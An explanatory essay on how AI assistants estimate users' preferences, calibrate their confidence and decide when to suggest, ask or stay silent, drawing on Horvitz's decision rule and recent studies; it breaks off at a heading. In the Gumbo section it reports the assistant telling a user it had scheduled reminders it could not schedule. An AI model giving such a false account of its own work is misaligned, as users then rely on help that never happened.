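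Preferences between very similar options are hard to predict, and so are exceptions to a person's usual taste. In Cheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more obviously. *An Information Theory Account of Preference Prediction Accuracy* distinguishes knowing that your partner dislikes romantic comedies from knowing that he nevertheless likes *When Harry Met Sally*. You can learn about the general dislike from a description of him, but learning about the exception usually takes evidence about that film or very similar ones.

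In Ahn and colleagues' data, a person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of their particular tendency on it, compared with 10% for the twins. An assistant choosing dinner would probably learn more from whether the diner finished her last risotto than from a two-hour interview about her life. If she has never tried risotto, the assistant could look at what she thought of other creamy rice dishes.

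## How confident an estimate should be

A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence supports an assistant's estimate of what a diner wants, however the assistant arrived at it. Grundy's estimates for groups had the same problem.

### Probability and amount of evidence

Suppose two assistants each estimate a 70% chance that a diner will choose a spicy dish over a mild one. The first estimate carries the weight of ten observations, seven spicy and three mild, and the second carries the weight of a hundred, 70 spicy and 30 mild. If the diner then orders something mild, the first estimate falls to 7/11, or 64%, and the second only to 70/101, or 69%.

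These figures come from applying Bayes' rule to a *beta distribution*, which spreads probability over the possible values of θ, the share of dinners at which she chooses spicy food in the long run:

P(θ) ∝ θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

The estimated probability that her next order is spicy is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each spicy order adds one to *a*, and each mild order adds one to *b*. When *a* is 7 and *b* is 3, the estimate is 70%. The standard deviation of θ, her true rate of spicy orders, is then 14 percentage points, so θ could easily be 55% or 85%. With 70 and 30, the estimate is still 70%, but the standard deviation is under 5 points.

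If the assistant is choosing one dish tonight and will never suggest anything to her again, only the 70% matters. The counts also matter if it can learn more, because they determine how far the next order should move the estimate.

A large survey doesn't necessarily justify a firm estimate about one person. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 people prefer spicy food, and most of the 10,000 choose the same way nearly every time. We know the group's rate precisely, but a new diner's first order is strong evidence of which she prefers. The 70% might count for only as much as one observation of her (a = 0.7, b = 0.3), in which case a single mild order would halve it to 35%.

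### Reducible and irreducible doubt

Some of the assistant's doubt about the next order comes from not knowing θ. This is *reducible uncertainty*, which more evidence about the person would remove. The rest is *irreducible variability*. Even if the assistant knew that θ was exactly 70%, she would still order something mild at 30% of dinners. If we measure doubt by the variance of the next order, the reducible share is 1/(a + b + 1):

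| What the 70% is worth | Estimate after one mild order | Share of the doubt that more evidence could remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 observation | 35% | 50% |
| 10 observations | 64% | 9% |
| 100 observations | 69% | 1% |

Asking the diner how often she likes spicy food would help a lot in the first row and hardly at all in the last, because her answer would lower the reducible uncertainty about her tastes but not the irreducible variability in what she wants from night to night. The assistant can still ask what she wants, but it would have to ask each night.

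How much uncertainty is irreducible depends on the evidence available. If a person orders spicy food whenever the weather is cold, their orders will look random to an assistant that ignores the weather.

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, apply these ideas to home assistants. They want an assistant to work out whether its confidence comes from data about the group or the individual, and whether its remaining uncertainty reflects varied tastes or missing data. If it relies mostly on other people's habits, it could ask whether the user usually wants the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches the desk. If it has data on the user's habits but not on the present situation, it could ask whether the user is working on the screen now. If the uncertainty persists after a lot of observation, the user may have no stable preference, so the assistant could stop asking and alternate between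 acceptable options.

An and colleagues also want an assistant to tell users where its confidence comes from. Users can't easily dispute "I am 72% confident", but if they learn that a suggestion is based mostly on other users' habits, they can reply "not true for me". This seems sensible, but their vision paper has no experiments, so we don't know whether people would correct more errors. The paper also cites evidence that explanations and displays of uncertainty can make people rely more on wrong suggestions.

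A single measure of uncertainty doesn't show whether more evidence would reduce it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates which styles of chatbot reply a user prefers and how uncertain that estimate is. One user had made only three choices, all consistent, and got a high uncertainty of 0.75. Another had made ten choices, spread over five styles, and got 0.56. More data would probably settle the first user's tastes but might never settle the second's, and the two numbers don't show which user is worth asking.

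### Calibration and the Brier score

An assistant can be well calibrated, with its 70% estimates right about 70% of the time, without knowing anything about individuals. If 10% of people are vegetarian, an assistant that gives everyone a 10% chance of being vegetarian is perfectly calibrated, but that estimate doesn't help it choose dinner for a particular person.

The *Brier score* also rewards telling people apart. It is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

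Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. An estimate of 70% adds 0.09 to the sum if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false.

In the dinner example, 10% of people are vegetarian, and another 8.1% aren't but order two meat-free dishes in a row anyway. Everyone else orders meat at least once, which rules out "vegetarian". After two dinners, an assistant that uses Bayes' rule gives the first two groups a 55% chance of being vegetarian and everyone else 0%, so its score is

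0.1 × (1 − 0.55)² + 0.081 × 0.55² = 0.045

We can compare this with an assistant that ignores the orders and one that mistakenly counts each order twice:

| Method | Two meat-free orders | Everyone else | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the orders | 10% | 10% | Yes | 0.090 |
| Uses Bayes' rule | 55% | 0% | Yes | 0.045 |
| Counts each order twice | 93% | 0% | No | 0.071 |

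Overconfidence wipes out more than half of the improvement from watching two dinners.

As *ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains, an agent gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score by stating its true belief. An agent that believes a claim is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if it says 70% and 0.25 if it says 90%.

Even perfect calibration doesn't usually bring the score to zero, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out. If a diner chooses spicy food at random 70% of the time, the best score anyone can expect is 0.21. A score is therefore hard to judge on its own. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) recommends comparing it with the score from always stating the base rate, which is p × (1 − p) when a share *p* of the claims are true.

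When predicting real people's choices between chatbot replies, Lee and colleagues' method was much better calibrated than a model that made the same predictions for everyone, but its probabilities were still not very informative. It cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. The Brier score fell only from 0.240 to 0.224, and giving every choice 50% would have scored 0.25.

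Calibration is hard to check for one person. If an assistant makes ten independent predictions with 70% confidence and is perfectly calibrated, it has about a 92% chance of getting five to nine right. Researchers therefore pool predictions about many people, but good calibration on average can hide consistent errors about unusual people.

### General User Models

General User Models, the system that Coco uses to turn its notes into statements about a user, gives each statement its own confidence. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, designed it to learn from anything a person does on a computer, such as reading emails or switching between windows. It stores what it infers as *propositions* in plain English, such as "User is invited to friend's wedding". Each comes with three further pieces of information:

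- **Confidence** runs from 0 to 1. An invitation on the screen justifies 1.0 for the wedding, but only 0.4 for the further guess that the user needs to buy or rent a suit.
- **Decay** describes how quickly the proposition is likely to go out of date. Someone who is debugging a program today may have finished tomorrow, but a doctoral student will probably still be one next month.
- **Grounds** are the observations behind the proposition, with a written explanation of how they support it.

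A privacy filter first tries to remove anything that the user wouldn't want the system to record. The system then works in three steps.

1. *Propose.* A language model explains what the new observations suggest, writes propositions and scores its support for each from 1 to 10. Its instructions tell it to be conservative, since the user may only have glanced at something that appeared on the screen.
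2. *Retrieve.* The system searches for earlier propositions on the same subject. It multiplies each one's relevance by exp(−2 × decay × age in days), so a proposition with a decay of 0.1 keeps 82% of its relevance after a day and 25% after a week.
3. *Revise.* The model compares the old and new propositions, then rewrites them and their confidence scores. If a score falls to zero, the proposition stays in the record but no longer appears in searches by default.

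In one example, the system assigned a confidence of 6 out of 10 to the proposition that a user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and then the same score to the proposition that the user had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. After revision, it assigned 10 to "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes".

Confidence of 100% looks too high. Suppose two independent observations would each justify 60% confidence in the same claim. Together they justify 69% if the claim started at 50%, and 95% if it started at 10%. The right figure depends on the prior estimate, which the system never states. The revised claim is also stronger than either original.

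Eighteen people each let the system process their last 200 emails, then judged ten of its propositions. They rated 76% as accurate, including all those with maximum confidence. Two simpler versions were about as accurate, at 73% and 74%, but the full version had much better confidence scores. Its Brier score was 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that could revise propositions but couldn't search for relevant older ones. Almost all of the full version's calibration error came from underconfidence.

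A second study recorded the screens of five people for five days while they used Gumbo, an assistant built on these models. They judged 79% of the propositions they checked to be accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28.

Shaikh and colleagues call both results well calibrated, which seems too generous. In the email study, giving every proposition 76% would have scored 0.18, almost the same as the system. In the screen study, giving every proposition 79% would have scored 0.17 and giving every one 50% would have scored 0.25, but the system did about as badly as if it had given every one 45%. Its confidence scores may still have ranked the propositions in roughly the right order, since participants noticed that plain facts about them tended to get higher confidence.

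One likely reason for the underconfidence is that the prompt asks how much evidence supports a proposition, while the Brier score treats the answer as the probability that it is true. These can differ a lot. For example, a few emails provide little evidence that someone likes music, but they probably do, because most people do. Grundy's ratings also mixed up the amount of evidence with the probability.

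Shaikh and colleagues prefer underconfidence because an overconfident system may wrongly assume that it knows what a user wants. That preference is reasonable for consequential decisions, but underconfidence could lead an assistant to ask about things it could safely assume. Developers could correct much of the underconfidence by checking how often propositions at each confidence level turn out to be true, then adjusting the scores.

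The system also made some confident errors. One participant had received a phishing email, and the system treated the email's contents as evidence of the participant's interests. The resulting proposition was completely wrong but had fairly high confidence.

### When confidence should fall

The phishing email should hardly have changed the estimate. An attacker sends the same message to thousands of people, so the participant was about equally likely to receive it whatever their interests were. An assistant therefore has to consider who produced the evidence. Shaikh and colleagues suggest filtering out malicious messages and asking users to confirm anything that seems out of character.

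Confidence should also be lower when several pieces of evidence have the same source. A restaurant booking may lead to a confirmation, a reminder and a request for a review, but all three emails concern one dinner. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) treats a person's choices as independent once we know their preferences. If someone orders two meat-free dishes because a vegetarian friend chose both restaurants, that assumption fails, and the second order adds little evidence about what the person prefers.

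Evidence from one setting may be a poor guide to another. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) separates a user's long-term profile from their preference on a particular request, which may change with the next one. Suppose our diner has chosen spicy food at 70 of 100 ordinary dinners and is now having dinner with her boss. The assistant could keep its estimate at 70% but count those 100 dinners as only ten observations. If she then orders something mild, its estimate for dinners with her boss would fall to 64%, compared with 69% if it had counted all 100 in full.

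Confidence should also fall over time, because people change. After four meat-free orders, the assistant gives a 93% probability that the person is vegetarian. Suppose one vegetarian in ten gives up the diet each year, and enough other people take it up to keep the share of vegetarians at 10%. Without new evidence, the estimate should fall to 84% after one year and 56% after five, about the same as after two recent orders. General User Models only partly account for this, because the decay score makes an old proposition harder to find but doesn't lower its confidence.

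Sometimes a single event makes old evidence irrelevant. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who cycles to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. The person never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should work it out. In 400 invented scenarios of this kind, the best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55% of requests correctly. It was right 92% of the time when a later remark implied a new value for the same fact, such as where the user lived, and the researchers asked directly whether the old belief still held. It was right only 30% of the time when a request took the old belief for granted.

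Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that, as soon as a new fact arrives, checks which old beliefs it undermines. This raised the score of a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, from 9% to 68%. *PACMI* (2026) similarly tracks which memories depend on which others, because an outdated memory can still look relevant to a request. It keeps old memories as a historical record, which is useful if, say, the cyclist's leg heals.

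### Are language models overconfident about their users?

Language models often go well beyond the evidence when they write about a user. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another model judged whether the three facts supported each claim, and its judgements agreed well with a human's. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims were unsupported.

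Some of these claims were unavoidable, since nobody can describe an apartment from a person's job and hobbies without making things up. The share of unsupported claims was 58% for that task and 27% for the gift task. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer and link it to evidence, the judge rejected fewer than 5% of the inferences, which suggests that the models could mostly stay within the evidence when asked to, even though they often didn't during other tasks.

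The models were less reliable at checking their own work afterwards. A small model, Qwen3-8B, rated 13% of its claims as unsupported when about 49% were. Models that rated fewer of their claims as unsupported tended to make more unsupported claims, although with only 12 models this could be chance. Within a single model, self-checks were moderately good at identifying the responses with the most unsupported claims. A developer could therefore use a model's self-checks to decide which of its claims to check first, but not to choose the most trustworthy model.

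Unsupported guesses can also accumulate in an assistant's memory. In a small test with two invented users, GPT-5.5 went from three facts to an average of 125 inferred attributes over eight rounds of conversation. It kept the inference that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to preserve earlier attributes, which probably made the problem worse. But Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, also found that models mostly acted on a remembered preference even when later evidence had cast doubt on it (59% of replies) or contradicted it (52%).

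These studies measure unsupported claims and misplaced reliance on memory, but neither tests whether predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. There is less evidence on numerical confidence. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) used digital twins to predict real workers' answers on a seven-point scale. Predictions made with more than 75% confidence were still off by 0.97 points on average, but the implied error for the rest was about 1.5 points, so the twins' confidence was informative.

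A model's stated confidence may reflect its general habits more than the difficulty of the question. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked four models to recommend products and say how confident they were that each one was in a shop's catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, while accuracy ranged from 39% for toys to 99% for films, so the models were overconfident about toys and underconfident about films. This test wasn't about users' tastes, but a model with the same habit would sound about equally sure of a diner's preferences whether it had years of evidence or almost none.

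How a developer asks for an estimate matters too. *BED-LLM* (2025) found that asking a model directly what it believes after a series of questions and answers often produces beliefs that contradict the earlier answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when it is their own than when a user gives it. Presenting the model's answer as if it came from the user reduced this overconfidence, but it is unclear whether this would work for subjective matters such as taste.

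Asking a second language model to check the estimate may not help. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers interviewed people about research reports that a system had personalised for them. They gave four language models the same background information and asked which parts each person had liked. None did better than always guessing the most common answer.

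## When to suggest, ask or say nothing

Being 55% sure that a diner is vegetarian might be enough for an assistant to mention a new vegetarian café, but not to cancel her table at a steakhouse. Whether to act on a guess depends on how likely it is to be right, how much a right guess would help her, and how much a wrong one would harm her.

### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

Microsoft researchers began working on this problem in 1993, in a project that Eric Horvitz describes in *Lumiere Project*. Lumiere watched what people did in a program such as Excel and used Bayesian models to estimate what they might need help with. It separately estimated the probability that they would welcome an offer of help. If that probability passed a threshold, a small window appeared with a suggestion. People could keep working without closing the window, which disappeared with the message "Sorry for the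 Bother" if they ignored it. A slider let them raise or lower the threshold by choosing "bother me less" or "bother me more".

Microsoft used only part of Lumiere in Office 97. The Office Assistant, best known as the paperclip Clippy, used Bayesian models to interpret people's questions, but it used much simpler rules to decide when to offer tips nobody had asked for. Horvitz writes that the researchers were concerned this would distract people. Clippy became notorious for interrupting, though we can't know whether people would have liked Lumiere's version better.

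### Horvitz's rule

Horvitz set out the reasoning behind such thresholds in 1999, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The person either wants help or doesn't, and the system either offers it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Let P be the probability that the person wants the suggestion. A wanted suggestion has a benefit B, an unwanted one has a cost F, and saying nothing when the person would have wanted a suggestion has a cost M. Saying nothing when they want nothing counts as zero. On average, then:

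value of suggesting = P × B − (1 − P) × F

value of saying nothing = −P × M

Suggesting is better when P × B − (1 − P) × F > −P × M. Collecting the terms that contain P gives P × (B + F + M) > F, so the system should make the suggestion when

P > F / (B + F + M)

If B is 3, F is 2 and M is 1, the threshold is 2/6, or 33%. A suggestion can therefore be worth making even when the person probably doesn't want it.

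The threshold changes with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption is worse when someone is concentrating on another task. If that raises F to 6, the threshold rises to 60%. Failing to help is worse when someone is in a hurry. If that raises M to 4 while F stays at 2, the threshold falls to 22%.

Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's email program that offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. It learned from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, to estimate the probability that a user reading a message would want to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, open the calendar and fill in an appointment, or ask first. Asking usually bothers people less than an unwanted action does, but it is slower than doing what they want. LookOut therefore used two probability thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked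 between the two, and acted above the upper one. Users could set both thresholds themselves, or say how good or bad each outcome would be and let LookOut calculate the thresholds.

Timing also matters. Horvitz found that the longer an email was, the longer people spent on it before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer to offer it on long emails. In a group, an interruption takes up everyone's attention, which should raise F, and people may disagree about the right moment. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) tests agents on real group chats, using the participants' own judgements of timing, and accepts several moments as reasonable.

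Horvitz's paper explains LookOut's design but includes no experiment showing that it made users better off. The rule is hard to dispute, because it picks the option with the higher average value, but it needs good estimates of P and of all the downsides. A system will interrupt too often if it is overconfident, or if its owner profits from suggestions and sets F too low.

### When a question is worth asking

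In the dinner example, suppose the assistant has to book one of two restaurants. The vegetarian restaurant is worth 4 to a vegetarian and 1 to anyone else. The steakhouse is worth −6 to a vegetarian and 4 to anyone else. Asking the diner whether she is vegetarian costs 0.5, for her time and attention, and then lets the assistant make the best choice. If P is the probability that she is vegetarian, the three options are worth:

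- vegetarian restaurant: 4P + 1 × (1 − P) = 1 + 3P
- steakhouse: −6P + 4 × (1 − P) = 4 − 10P
- asking: 4 − 0.5 = 3.5

Asking is better than suggesting the steakhouse when P is above 5%, and better than suggesting the vegetarian restaurant when P is below 83%. So the assistant should ask when P is between 5% and 83%.

| Meat-free orders in a row | Probability of "vegetarian" | Steakhouse | Vegetarian restaurant | Asking | Best option |
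|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.5 | Ask |
| 1 | 27% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | Ask |
| 2 | 55% | −1.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | Ask |
| 3 | 80% | −4.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 | Ask |
| 4 | 93% | −5.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 | Suggest the vegetarian restaurant |

Before the assistant has seen any orders, there is a 90% chance that she eats meat. It should still ask, because taking a vegetarian to a steakhouse is much worse than asking an unnecessary question. After three meat-free orders, asking is only slightly better than suggesting the vegetarian restaurant. After four, the assistant should suggest the vegetarian restaurant.

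This assumes that people always answer correctly. If their answers are right 98% of the time, as with the remark "I'm not vegetarian" in the original example, asking is worth slightly less and the upper threshold falls to 78%. The assistant should then suggest the vegetarian restaurant after three meat-free orders. When it should switch from asking to suggesting also depends on which explanations for the orders it considers. If it allows for people who always order the cheapest dish, the probability that the person is vegetarian is only 48% after four meat-free orders, so it should still ask.

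Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general form of this calculation, which comes from decision theory:

net value of a question = expected value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now − cost of the question

After two meat-free orders, the net value of asking is 4 − 2.66 − 0.5 = 0.84. The agent should ask the question with the highest net value, or choose without asking if no question has a positive net value.

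This differs from asking whichever question would most reduce the agent's doubt, which is one of the ways Pep chooses its questions. Suppose the only restaurant open tonight serves both steak and good vegetarian food. Asking the diner whether she is vegetarian would still tell the assistant just as much about her, but it wouldn't help with tonight's booking, because the assistant would book the same restaurant whatever she said.

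The assistant should be more willing to ask when the stakes are high. If every restaurant's value, positive or negative, were ten times as large, and asking still subtracted 0.5, the assistant should ask whenever P was between 0.5% and 98%. The range is the same if the values are unchanged but her answer will be useful for ten dinners, provided that the assistant wouldn't otherwise learn whether she is vegetarian. This is a reason to ask about lasting preferences early.

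Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and simulate possible answers. In one test, a model had to either identify an animal for 1 point or diagnose a disease for 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both tasks, and in the paper's example, the model asked more questions before diagnosing the disease than before identifying the animal. Across all the tests, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition.

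It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was higher. In the guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.0 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.7 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.2, it scored −1.0, while asking nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities should have recognized that the questions weren't worth the penalty, so the model presumably overestimated how much it would learn.

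### Reversible actions and several options

Besides asking, an assistant can deal with uncertainty by making its mistakes less harmful. Horvitz recommends making unwanted help easy to dismiss, which lowers F and therefore the threshold for offering it. With B at 3 and M at 1, an action with an F of 1 is worth taking if the probability that the person wants it is above 20%, while an action with an F of 36 is worth taking only above 90%. An assistant might reasonably draft a reply to an email above 20% but send it only above 90%.

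Acting without asking is safer when the person can undo the action and is likely to notice a mistake in time. Suppose the assistant provisionally books the steakhouse and tells the diner. If she objects because she is vegetarian, the assistant moves the booking to the vegetarian restaurant, which reduces the value of the outcome by 1. If every vegetarian would object, the provisional booking is worth 3 to a vegetarian and 4 to anyone else, so it is better than asking whenever P is below 50%. But people often let mistakes pass. If only 60% of vegetarians would object, the booking is worth an average of −0.6 to a vegetarian and is better than asking only when P is below 11%.

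Another option is to suggest something that suits everyone fairly well. If a restaurant with a mixed menu is worth 3.6 to both vegetarians and meat-eaters, it is always better than asking, which is worth 3.5. The steakhouse is then the best choice only if P is below 4%, and the vegetarian restaurant only if P is above 87%. Horvitz calls this approach "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week.

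The assistant can also offer two restaurants and let the diner pick. This takes some of her attention, as a question does, but she only has to say what she wants tonight. She doesn't have to reveal whether she is vegetarian, which she may consider private. However, her pick may be less useful than a direct answer for choosing the next dinner.

### Gumbo

Horvitz's rule is difficult to apply because someone has to supply values for the benefits and harms. Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on General User Models, uses a language model to estimate them. When the system infers something new about the user, the language model proposes five suggestions and estimates the probability that the user would find each one valuable. It then estimates B, F and M for each suggestion from what the system has inferred, and Gumbo applies the rule.

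The rule still let through too many suggestions. Shaikh and colleagues explain that it treats each suggestion separately, but the tenth in an hour is more annoying than the first. They therefore limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute, which still allows 60 an hour.

The way Gumbo gets its estimates may also contribute to the problem. B and M are easy to confuse, because the main harm in not making a useful suggestion is that the user misses its benefit. Suppose a suggestion has a benefit of 6 if wanted and a harm of 6 if unwanted, and saying nothing does no harm beyond the lost benefit. The threshold is then 50%. If the language model also counts the lost benefit as a harm of saying nothing, M becomes 6 and the threshold falls to 33%. Shaikh and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

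Gumbo also starts work on suggestions before the user accepts them, if the work has no irreversible side effects. For a wedding, it might search for places to rent a suit but not order one. This makes a good suggestion more useful, because the user also gets the results of that work.

On the first day of the five-day trial, Gumbo only observed the participants. The five participants rated 25% of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, which Shaikh and colleagues call strong or excellent. One participant got a plan for moving house that took account of their budget, roommate and moving date, although half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. Two participants wanted to keep using Gumbo after the study. But all five either knew the researchers or knew someone who did, and the study didn't compare Horvitz's rule with a simpler way of choosing suggestions.

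If we count just that 25% of suggestions as wanted, Gumbo did more good than harm only if B + M was, on average, more than three times F. Many of the poorer suggestions offered help with things that people were already finishing or had already done.

Participants judged that about 21% of suggestions were on the right track but failed in execution. Gumbo told one person it had scheduled reminders for him when it had no way to do so. Horvitz's four outcomes don't include the case where the person wants the help and the system only appears to provide it. This can be worse than saying nothing, because someone who expects a reminder may not set their own. An agent should therefore also estimate how likely it is to succeed and multiply B by that probability.

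### What people prefer, and what language models do

Dey and colleagues asked people when they would want an assistant to act on a preference it remembers. They distinguish three situations. In one of their examples, a user says she likes savoury food, so the preference is *established*. She later mentions exploring local bakeries, which makes it *uncertain*. Eventually she says she has come to enjoy something sweet, so the preference is *revised*.

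Annotators read 500 conversations in five languages, with three annotators for each, and chose between replies that took different approaches:

| What the assistant does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the remembered preference | 90% | 9% | 6% |
| Asks for missing information | 2% | 27% | 20% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2% | 28% | 25% |
| Offers options without committing to one | 4% | 27% | 23% |
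| Adapts to the new evidence | 1% | 10% | 26% |

People clearly want an assistant to act on an established preference without asking again. When a preference is uncertain, they divide almost equally among the two kinds of question and a set of options, and don't want the assistant to act as if nothing had changed. Even after a revision, only about a quarter preferred the assistant to simply adapt. However, these annotators were judging other people's conversations and didn't have to answer the questions, so they may have underestimated how annoying the questions would be.

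Dey and colleagues counted an approach as acceptable if it belonged to the group that people mostly chose in that situation. They then tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7:

| | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable approach when writing freely | 83% | 37% | 48% |
| Acceptable approach when picking from four replies | 90% | 82% | 84% |

Picking a reply is easier than writing one, since two of the four options were always acceptable and a random choice would be right half the time. But that can't explain why the models did so much worse at writing when a preference was uncertain. They could also carry out the right approach, since they followed it 95% of the time when the researchers told them which one to use. Without that instruction, they usually acted on the old preference.

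Prompting didn't fix this. Dey and colleagues tried explaining the approaches, giving examples, asking the models to reason step by step and supplying an accurate history of the user's preferences. Examples raised the share of acceptable replies by 4.7 percentage points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 for established ones. Some prompts made the models more cautious in general, so they also hedged when people wanted them to act.

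The researchers then applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of four smaller models. It correctly identified whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised about 80% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This information seemed to be present in the models, but they didn't seem to use it when choosing an approach.

Training helped more. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised these four models' average share of acceptable approaches from 48% to 55.5%. Dey and colleagues then added a reward for matching the mix of approaches that people preferred in each situation, with the model's own mix measured from its internal activity. This raised the share to 65.5%, or 66.5% with a further adjustment. Simulated users still accepted fewer than half of the replies, so the models needed to learn more than which approach to choose.

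### Asking too little and asking badly

Language models also often fail to benefit from the questions they ask. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) told 21 models to find out how a simulated user wanted a problem explained, then answer it. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task (29%), the answers fitted the user's preferences worse on average than answers written without asking questions. The 29% is a share of combinations, so we can't infer from it what share of individual conversations went wrong.

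The models could ask up to five questions but asked fewer than 1.5 on average. Conversations with more questions tended to end in better-fitting answers (a correlation of 0.45). Li and colleagues suggest that after learning a little about the user, models changed parts of their answers that were already fine. For example, a diner who says she likes spicy food might get a dish so hot that she can't taste the vegetables.

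When Li and colleagues made models ask a fixed number of questions, extra questions made the answers fit the user's preferences better on social problems but worse on mathematics and science. Personalising also made the models less accurate. They solved 65% of the problems normally, 62% when they were given the user's preferences and 60% when they had to ask for them. Most of the loss therefore came from trying to satisfy the preferences rather than from asking about them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at both.

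People also get tired of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures this with an "attention cost", which gives each question 1 point, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it isn't worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, and 75% of the time they judged the one with the higher attention cost to be more tiring. It mattered whether the questions were worth asking, but their length made little difference.

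The main experiment used eight models in customer service and online shopping, with simulated users who gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the models asked 2.8 questions per conversation on average. Zhang and colleagues compared this with strict limits:

| Limit | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the total score kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
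| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column makes the limits on questions look less harmful than they are, because models got much of their score without asking any. A limit of one question removed half of the gain that asking could provide. But questions after the third added only about half as much per unit of attention as questions did on average.

Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of the method from Dong and colleagues didn't reduce it at all. Their version estimated how much an answer would reveal about what the user needed, rather than how much it would improve the result. That may be why it did badly, since an answer can be informative without changing what the agent should do.

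Some models are much better at asking questions than others. On telephone and internet support problems, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A model that asks good questions should therefore have a higher limit on how many it can ask. With a moderate value placed on the user's attention, the best number of questions was two or three for the three most efficient models and one for the other five.

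Models can also improve by checking their questions before they ask them. Zhang and colleagues had each model compare a proposed question with a record of what the user had already said and what the agent had found out. This check reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss in the score. It removed 20% of the least useful questions but only 5% of the most useful. Without the record, checking did more harm than good.

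An agent that asks fewer pointless questions may still fail to ask the necessary ones. In the shopping test, users had about seven requirements that they didn't mention at first, and even models with no limit discovered only 31% of them. An agent can also answer a user's request and add a few things the user may not have considered, which interrupts them less than a separate question. *PROPER Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, with a limit on the additions and at most one question. Another language model usually rated the system's answers above those its underlying model gave without it, but the researchers didn't ask users.

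The right number of questions also depends on how much people volunteer. A diner who says "somewhere cheap, and I don't eat meat" has already answered the question the assistant most needed to ask. With a limit of one question, checking against the record raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the model asked about, but lowered the score by 2.5 points when they followed the tests' original instructions. Zhang and colleagues don't know which kind of user is more realistic.

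## When an objection should overrule the estimate

People will sometimes tell an assistant that it is wrong, however carefully it chooses its suggestions and questions. The decision may be theirs anyway, but an objection is also evidence about what they want. The strength of that evidence depends on who would be likely to make the objection.

In the dinner example, the remark "I'm not vegetarian" cut the probability of "vegetarian" from 55% to 2.5%, because the assistant assumed that vegetarians would hardly ever say it. Suppose instead that it expects vegetarians to say it 30% of the time, perhaps so that the group doesn't change restaurants for them, and others to say it 90% of the time. The products are then 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and 0.081 × 0.9 = 0.073, so the probability of "vegetarian" falls only to 29%.

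Only the assistant's model of the diner has changed. Her remark is now three times as likely to come from a non-vegetarian as from a vegetarian, down from 49 times.

This can change which restaurant the assistant books. With the values used earlier, if the probability that she is vegetarian is 2.5%, the steakhouse is worth 3.75 and the vegetarian restaurant 1.1. If the probability is 29%, the steakhouse is worth 1.1 and the vegetarian restaurant 1.9, so the assistant would book the vegetarian restaurant even though she has just said that she isn't vegetarian. It would choose the steakhouse only if it thought a non-vegetarian was more than about four times as likely as a vegetarian to make her remark. An assistant could try to estimate that ratio from other people's denials, but it would need a way to find out which were true.

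### Obeying or acting on the estimate

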